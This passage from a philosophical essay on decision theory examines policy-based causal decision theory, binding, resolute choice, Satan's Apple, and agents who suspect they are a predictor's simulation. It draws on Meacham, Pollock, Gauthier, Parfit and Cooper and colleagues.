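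The defence of ignoring observations is that it helps in other cases, such as the hitchhiker's. If the hitchhiker follows CDT or EDT, the driver leaves him in the desert. Under Barnett's theory, a hitchhiker who has reached the city disregards his observation that he is safe. He still counts dying in the desert as a possible result of being someone who doesn't pay, so he pays. Because the driver can foresee this, she rescues him.

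This is weaker support than Barnett needs. The hitchhiker pays for a rescue he has received, and he received it because he is someone who pays. The agent who hands over $5 has received nothing, and her policy had no influence on how the coin landed. Under a less demanding rule, agents would ignore only observations that their policies helped to cause. The hitchhiker would still pay the driver, and the agent in the coin case would refuse to give the psychologist $5. But before the toss, she would pay a fee to be bound to hand over the $5, even though she would save the fee by handing it over without being bound. If she ignores how the coin landed, she avoids this inconsistency but loses $5 whenever it lands tails.

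The peppermint example also applies to this case. Under the usual version of policy-CDT, an agent whose first choice comes after the toss refuses to pay. But if she had to decide about a peppermint before the psychologist made his prediction and tossed the coin, and she thought there was any chance that he would run his game, her best policy would be to pay.

### Situations the agent didn't foresee

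The peppermint matters only because on Thursday the agent gives Saturday's problem some small probability. If she had never thought of it, policies that differ only in what she does on Saturday would all have the same value on Thursday, so choosing the best policy would give her no guidance for Saturday. The same is true of a buyer who first hears of the sale on Tuesday. If he fell back on CDT, he would buy a box.

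Meacham's theory avoids the gap if ur-priors give every possible problem some probability, but nobody knows what their ur-priors are in that much detail. The alternative is to ask which policy the agent would have chosen if she had known the rules. But if the buyer had known on Saturday about the sale, he might have spent the day planning how to outwit the seller, and his state of mind would have been different when she examined him on Sunday. She actually based her prediction on his general way of making decisions. This is a good reason to judge dispositions or decision procedures, as Fisher and Barnett do, since an agent can be disposed to do something in a situation she has never considered.

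Even so, she has to distinguish the rules of a problem from her own position in it. In the Curious Benefactor, she learns both in one conversation. Barnett has her use what she was told about the game and ignore what she was told about the coin.

This makes it important how far she trusts the psychologist. Suppose she gives a probability h to his being honest, and otherwise takes him for a swindler who asks for money only after tails. If she ignores the coin, being someone who pays is worth

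h × $499,997.50 − (1 − h) × $5,

which is positive whenever h is above about one in 100,000. She would refuse a man she knew to be a swindler, as Barnett says, but she would pay one she was 99.99% sure was a swindler. An agent who takes the coin into account refuses both.

### Plans that differ in scope

John Pollock agrees that agents should often choose several acts together, but denies that they can do so by ranking plans as they would rank acts. In *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, Pollock (2003) notes that people usually justify choosing the plan with the highest expected value by appealing to classical decision theory, which evaluates acts one at a time. He argues that the two approaches are incompatible, so anyone who wants to choose by plan must first show that classical decision theory is wrong where they conflict.

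In *Against Optimality*, Pollock describes a difficulty with comparing plans that differ in scope. Suppose a buyer can choose between two equally good boxes, B1 and B2. The plan "buy B2 on Tuesday and collect a $10 refund from the grocer on Wednesday" has a higher expected value than the plan "buy B1 on Tuesday", but this is no reason to prefer B2, because the buyer could collect the refund whichever box he bought.

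Plans also affect one another's value. Booking a taxi to the station and asking a friend for a lift may each be a good plan, but asking for a lift is worth little to someone who already plans to take a taxi. Pollock (2000), in *Locally Global Planning*, therefore proposes that an agent merge her plans into a single "master plan" and judge a new plan by how much it adds to the master plan's value.

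Policy-CDT avoids both difficulties within a given sequence of choices. Every policy covers the whole sequence, so no two differ in scope, and none leaves out a choice that another policy could settle. But someone has to specify where the sequence starts and ends. The peppermint case raises this question about the start, and the grocer's refund raises it about the end. If a policy covers everything the agent may ever do, as in Meacham's theory, the question does not arise, but the agent has far too many policies to compare. With only 300 independent yes-or-no choices ahead of her, she has 2^300 policies, or about 2 × 10^90.

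In *Plans And Decisions*, Pollock (2005) concludes that finding an optimal plan is not the goal of rational choice, however "optimal" is defined. His agent keeps improving her master plan for as long as she can and never reaches a final answer.

An agent who plans in this way loses some of the protection that policy-CDT offers. Suppose the buyer's master plan doesn't yet cover Tuesday, and on Monday he considers adding "decline the opt-out". If he evaluates this addition by predicting what he will do at the sale, he values it at −$0.25 and pays the $0.20 to opt out. To see that paying is a mistake, he has to consider Monday's and Tuesday's choices together, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that he will think to do this before he has to answer the seller.

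## Why an agent would carry out a policy it no longer prefers

An agent who has found her best policy still has to carry it out one choice at a time. In the opt-out case, this is easy for a buyer who judges his policies on Monday. His policy is to decline the offer and then buy a box, and on Tuesday CDT also ranks buying that box first. If he had judged his policies on Saturday, he would have settled on buying nothing, and on Tuesday he would have to turn down a box that CDT values at $0.50 or more.

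In Ahmed's insurance case, the agent faces the difficulty even if she judges her policies at the first choice. Under policy-CDT, she should take both boxes and bet that the predictor was wrong, but once she has taken both boxes, CDT favours the opposite bet. In Gallow's three-box cycle, her policy is to keep her box, but CDT always favours paying $60 to swap it.

Meacham discusses a case from Reed Richter in which the agent is repeatedly tempted to abandon his policy. The man in Death in Damascus is standing halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour's walk from each, with five hours left until nightfall. If he is still in the desert by then, jackals will eat him, which is worse than meeting Death in a city. Whenever he walks some way toward one city, he grows more confident that Death is waiting there, so he turns back. Under act-by-act CDT, he wanders for four hours, tired and thirsty,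 then heads for the nearer city because he has no time left to turn back. Walking straight to that city would have dominated wandering first, but he would have had to keep going while the other city looked safer.

### Extra options and extra willpower

The man would be fine if he could bind himself to one city. He could do so with extra options or with extra willpower. Meacham distinguishes these two senses of binding, which solve different problems.

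Meacham represents extra options by adding "binding acts" to every choice point in a decision tree, one for each strategy the agent could follow. Each binding act takes her directly to the outcome that its strategy would have produced. In Gallow's cycle, she could choose "B, with no swap allowed" at the start. CDT can recommend this as it would any other single act. But the acts available to an agent partly define her decision problem, so adding binding acts gives her a different problem.

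Extra willpower gives an agent no new options, and Meacham points out that it makes no difference to someone who follows CDT at every choice. She would carry out a plan that agrees with CDT anyway, and she can't carry out any other plan while still following CDT. Willpower therefore helps only if some other theory of rational choice requires her to use it. Policy-CDT has to be such a theory, because the buyer is supposed to follow his policy although nothing forces him to.

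The boundary between the two senses isn't perfectly sharp. Meacham allows that we might describe an iron-willed person's decision to follow a plan as a single act that leads directly to the plan's outcome. The argument from control also wouldn't apply to such a person, since her decision today would settle what she did tomorrow.

### Satan's Apple

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) defends ordinary decision theory by appealing to the first kind of binding. Its puzzles involve infinities instead of predictors. In Satan's Apple, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, which are 1/2 of the apple, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each piece is worth its size to Eve. He offers her the first piece after one minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so that he has offered her all of them within two minutes. If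 she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10 to her.

Eve thinks that accepting one piece has no bearing on what she does about the others. If she is going to accept infinitely many others, refusing this piece won't save her. If she is going to accept only finitely many, this piece won't get her expelled. Either way she is better off accepting it. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing everything. Evidential decision theory leads her to the same result.

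Choosing a policy doesn't straightforwardly solve this problem. If Eve accepts the first n pieces and refuses the rest, she gets

1 − 1/2ⁿ,

which is higher for every larger n, so no policy is best. In fact every policy is dominated. Accepting one more piece dominates any policy of accepting finitely many, and refusing everything dominates any policy of accepting infinitely many. Meacham handles such cases by letting the agent choose anything close enough to the upper limit, which is 1 here. If being within a thousandth is close enough, Eve may decide to take ten pieces and stop. But when Satan holds out the eleventh, she would gain 1/2048 by taking it and stopping there instead, and she can say the same of the twelfth.

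Arntzenius and colleagues reject the view that a sequence of choices, such as Eve's, can be irrational when each choice in it is rational. They discuss a different puzzle, in which God repeatedly offers Donald Trump two extra days in Heaven later if he first spends one more day in Hell. Each deal is a good one, so Trump accepts every evening and never leaves Hell. They argue that a norm for whole sequences would have no motivational force, because people face particular decisions at particular times. If every choice is rational, decision theory provides no grounds for criticizing the agent.

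Some defenders of causal decision theory blame the losses on the agents' inability to bind themselves. Meacham generalises this defence into the Binding Principle, on which a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. The principle would excuse the sure loss in the opt-out case, because a causal decision theorist who could bind himself on Monday would bind himself to buying a box and never pay the $0.20. It would also excuse the wandering in the desert.

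Satan's Apple may also weaken the case for policy-CDT, because that case relies partly on treating sure losses as a sign of irrationality. In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, Bartha, Barker and Hájek note that Eve can be money-pumped although nothing is obviously wrong with her preferences. They consider solutions that appeal to binding or to how agents deliberate, and conclude that if these fail, money-pump arguments are invalid. One could still trust such arguments when the number of choices is finite, as it is in every predictor case discussed here.

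### Whether inability to bind oneself is an excuse

Meacham rejects the Binding Principle by comparing it with the claim that causal decision theory's troubles in Death in Damascus don't matter because they disappear if the man can randomise. A man who can toss a coin that Death can't predict has a 50% chance of surviving, while a man without a coin is almost certain to die. But giving him a coin changes his situation, and the question was what he should do without one. In the same way, if Eve could bind herself, she would be safe, but she would be in a different situation. Omniscience would help her too, and nobody thinks this excuses a theory that gives bad advice to people who aren't omniscient.

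He does accept the weaker principle that a bad result doesn't count against any particular decision rule if no rule could avoid it without binding. But some rules do avoid it in Eve's case. Meacham's own cohesive theory permits her to stop after finitely many pieces, and theories like McClennen's require her to stop if she has already planned to.

Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, adds that the excuse proves too much. Consider Parfit's hitchhiker, whom the driver will rescue only if she expects him to pay her afterwards. If he were charming enough to talk any driver into rescuing him, following CDT wouldn't harm him. By the reasoning behind the Binding Principle, we could then say that drivers leave causal decision theorists in the desert because they lack charm, when in Greene's view the reason is that they would choose not to pay once rescued.

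The principle would also deprive causal decision theorists of one of their replies to the argument from riches. Meacham describes Frank Arntzenius's example of someone who bets on ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on them wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. An evidential decision theorist who hears that she will win would rather win $2 than $1, and if she hears that she will lose, she would rather lose $1 than $2. She therefore always backs the Red Sox and loses $7 on average, while a causal decision theorist backs the Yankees and gains $7 on average. But an evidential decision theorist who could bind herself beforehand would also back the Yankees, so the Binding Principle excuses her loss. It doesn't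 excuse a causal decision theorist whose predictor made its forecast before she was born, because binding herself wouldn't help.

Schwarz is more sympathetic to the idea behind the principle. He accepts Meacham's parallel with randomising, but he had already argued that an ideally rational agent needs the capacity to randomise, so he is inclined to say that it also needs the capacity to bind itself. This claim is about what ideal agents can do, so a buyer who lacks the capacity can't use it to decide how to act.

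Schwarz also denies that binding makes it rational to decide against CDT. Suppose an agent binds herself to taking one box before Newcomb's predictor examines her. She has effectively turned her later self into an automaton, who executes a plan when the boxes appear rather than weighing her beliefs and goals and deciding to take one box. In his view, a rational agent may end up taking one box even though nobody can rationally decide to do so.

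If an agent in the insurance case keeps to her policy in this way, she makes only one decision, at the start, and her later bet is an effect of it. She never makes a decision that is irrational by CDT's standards. But if she can still reconsider when the time comes to bet, she needs a reason to do as she planned. McClennen and Gauthier both tried to supply one.

### Resolute choice

In *Connections*, a chapter of his 1990 book, McClennen describes resolute choice as a solution to the dynamic inconsistency of agents who evaluate options in ways that conflict with standard expected utility theory. He did not design it for causal decision theorists, who maximise expected utility in Newcomb-like problems, so his argument needs some adapting to apply to them.

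McClennen's account of resolute choice treats an agent's earlier and later selves as partners who have to coordinate. According to Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen doesn't think the later self is wholly independent, because earlier deliberation can produce a rule that shapes later preferences. He thinks the later self has an incentive to respect the earlier one's resolve when doing so is best for the two of them together. Without such coordination, the agent has to protect herself from her own later choices, which takes money or effort that both selves would rather have kept. *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a chapter of Piper's book, explains that a plan must therefore be defensible both when she makes it and when she acts on it.

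This works fairly well in Gallow's cycle, where both selves do better if they coordinate on keeping the box. The later self still thinks she could gain by swapping, as a player in a prisoner's dilemma thinks he could gain by defecting, but she can at least see that she benefits from the arrangement.

In the insurance case, McClennen's requirement counts against the policy that policy-CDT selects, because the later self would prefer the outcome they get without coordinating. Both selves would accept the sure $25 from taking one box and betting that the predictor was wrong, so a resolute chooser who needed both selves to agree would have reason to choose that policy instead.

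Another problem, which Greene raises, is that a resolute chooser must actually have made a resolution. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent learns of the predictor only after it has made its prediction. She has had no chance to make a resolution, so under McClennen's theory she should take both boxes. Policy-CDT doesn't require a resolution, so it covers more cases, but it also can't provide one as a reason for her to act.

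Even an actual resolution may be hard to form if the agent expects to have no reason to act on it. Gregory Kavka illustrated this with a billionaire who will pay someone $1,000,000 for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day. She would be paid before the afternoon and could keep the money without drinking. Greene notes that if she could choose her intentions, under CDT she should form this one before midnight and drop it afterwards, at no loss. If the billionaire instead paid only those he predicted would drink, dropping the intention would probably cost her the million. An agent in Newcomb-like problems therefore has to be someone who will carry out her policy, not just someone who sincerely adopts it.

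### Gauthier and rational irrationality

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier locates an agent's reason for carrying out a policy it no longer prefers in the way the agent deliberates. He starts from the aim that one's life go as well as possible. He holds that the right way to deliberate is the one that best serves this aim, and that an act is rational if it results from deliberating in that way.

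Gauthier adapts an example from David Hume about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and the other's a week later, and each would do better if they harvested both fields together. The second farmer will help first only if he expects the first to return the favour. But once the first farmer has his harvest in, helping takes work and gains him nothing. He wouldn't help if he maximised expected utility at every choice, and if the second farmer can foresee this, the first has to harvest alone. Gauthier thinks it is rational for the first farmer to help when his turn comes, because farmers who deliberate in a way that leads them to help do better.

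Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, tries to refute this. It can be rational to acquire a disposition because having it is beneficial, even though some of the acts it leads to are irrational. Suppose a drug would make the agent in the insurance case bet that the predictor was wrong. At the first choice, she values the policy with that bet at $35 and expects −$15 without the drug, so she would pay up to $50 for the drug. This shows that the drug is worth having by her own standards, but not that an agent who has taken both boxes without it should make the bet.

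Threats make the objection more pressing. Someone disposed to carry out a ruinous threat may never have to, because other people give way. But if somebody defies him, carrying out the threat leaves him worse off than if he had never made it. Gauthier recognised that deterrent threats were a difficulty for his approach. By contrast, the farmer who keeps his word and the hitchhiker who pays for his rescue both come out ahead overall. An agent who makes the losing bet in the insurance case is closer to the man whose threat failed, because she expects to do worse than if she had never adopted her policy.

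A defender of policy-CDT can reply that Parfit judges the later act by the wrong standard. Meacham says his cohesive theory requires no willpower, plans, foresight or earlier commitment. Like CDT, it is a rule for choosing acts. If we read policy-CDT the same way, the agent asks at her second choice which policy was best at the first choice, gets the same answer as before, and acts on it. She has no opposing preference to overcome unless she also ranks her acts by CDT.

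But she then needs a reason to follow this rule instead of CDT. Meacham thinks we are justified in accepting a decision rule to the extent that it gives intuitively correct advice. Policy-CDT gives such advice in the cycle and desert cases. But in the insurance case, its advice to turn down a sure $25 for a gamble that loses $45 on average hardly seems intuitive.

### An agent who might be the simulation

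A causal decision theorist would need neither willpower nor a new rule to carry out her policy if CDT recommended each act in it when the time came. This can happen if she thinks she might be a simulation that the predictor is running.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the idea with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is right 75% of the time. It tosses a coin. On heads, it decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes only that box. She could therefore be the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails, or the simulation. Under a rule called generalised thirding, she divides her credence in proportion to how many copies of her she would expect to find in each situation, so each gets one third. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the real agent to find $1,000,000. If she is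 real, it costs her $1,000. The causal advantage of taking one box is therefore

⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $1,000 ≈ $332,667.

The same reasoning can keep an agent to her policy in Gallow's cycle. Suppose the predictor makes his forecast by simulating her once, and she gives a 50% chance to being the simulation. She has picked A and is thinking of paying $60 to swap it for B. If she is real, swapping gains her $40. If she is the simulation, swapping changes the forecast from A to B, which leaves the real agent $100 worse off whether that agent keeps A or swaps it. Swapping is therefore worth

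½ × $40 − ½ × $100 = −$30

compared with keeping A, so CDT itself now tells her to keep it. It would do so at any credence in being the simulation above two-sevenths.

But these beliefs wouldn't make her carry out policy-CDT's choice in the insurance case, where the predictor forecasts only how many boxes she takes. He could end his simulation before the bet, and even a simulated bet wouldn't affect what he put in the boxes. After taking both boxes, she would still bet that he was right.

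Cooper and colleagues prove general results about when CDT and such beliefs permit the best policy. By "best" they mean the policy with the highest average payoff by EDT's standards, judged in advance, which often differs from the one that policy-CDT selects. They describe the predictor, or anyone else whose behaviour depends on the agent's, by a dependence function. Given the probabilities with which she chooses each act, this function gives the probabilities with which the other party acts. They also use a version of CDT that permits only ratifiable policies. If π is her policy and π(a) the probability it gives to act a, their main theorems state that CDT permits π exactly when

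∂E[u | π]/∂π(a) ≤ 0 for every act a.

Shifting the agent's policy slightly toward any act wouldn't raise her average payoff. The best policy always meets this condition, because no change improves on it.

The simplest version of the proof assumes that the other party behaves exactly as if it ran a fixed number of simulations and applied a rule to what they did. If the dependence function is only continuous, so that small changes in the agent's policy never produce sudden jumps in the other party's behaviour, models with more and more simulations approximate it, and some of the policies CDT permits in these models converge on the best ones. If the function is also differentiable, the proof does not need literal simulations. Instead, the agent gives more credence to being a given party the more strongly that party's behaviour responds to small changes in her policy.

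All of these results assume that, given everyone's probabilities, each random choice is independent of the others. Cooper and colleagues show that the results need this assumption. They also prove that if the dependence function is allowed to jump, there is a problem in which no reasonable beliefs about being a simulation make CDT permit the best policy. "Reasonable" here means roughly that the agent takes seriously the possibility of being any exact copy of her that might exist, and gives no credence to situations that couldn't arise. The dependence function would jump, for example, if a seller emptied both boxes at the slightest tendency to randomise.

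Even when the theorems apply, CDT may permit other policies besides the best one. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who has to make her choice twice without remembering the first time, and who counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³,

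and Dorothea's average payoff is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)². Dorothea can treat Theodora as running three simulations of her each time and usually doing what the majority do. CDT then permits three policies: never cooperating, cooperating about 36% of the time, and cooperating about 88% of the time. Their average payoffs are about 2.08, 1.68 and 2.19. The last is the best policy available and the second is the worst. If Dorothea expects to follow the best policy, she has no reason to abandon it, but if she expects to follow the worst, she has no reason to abandon that one either.
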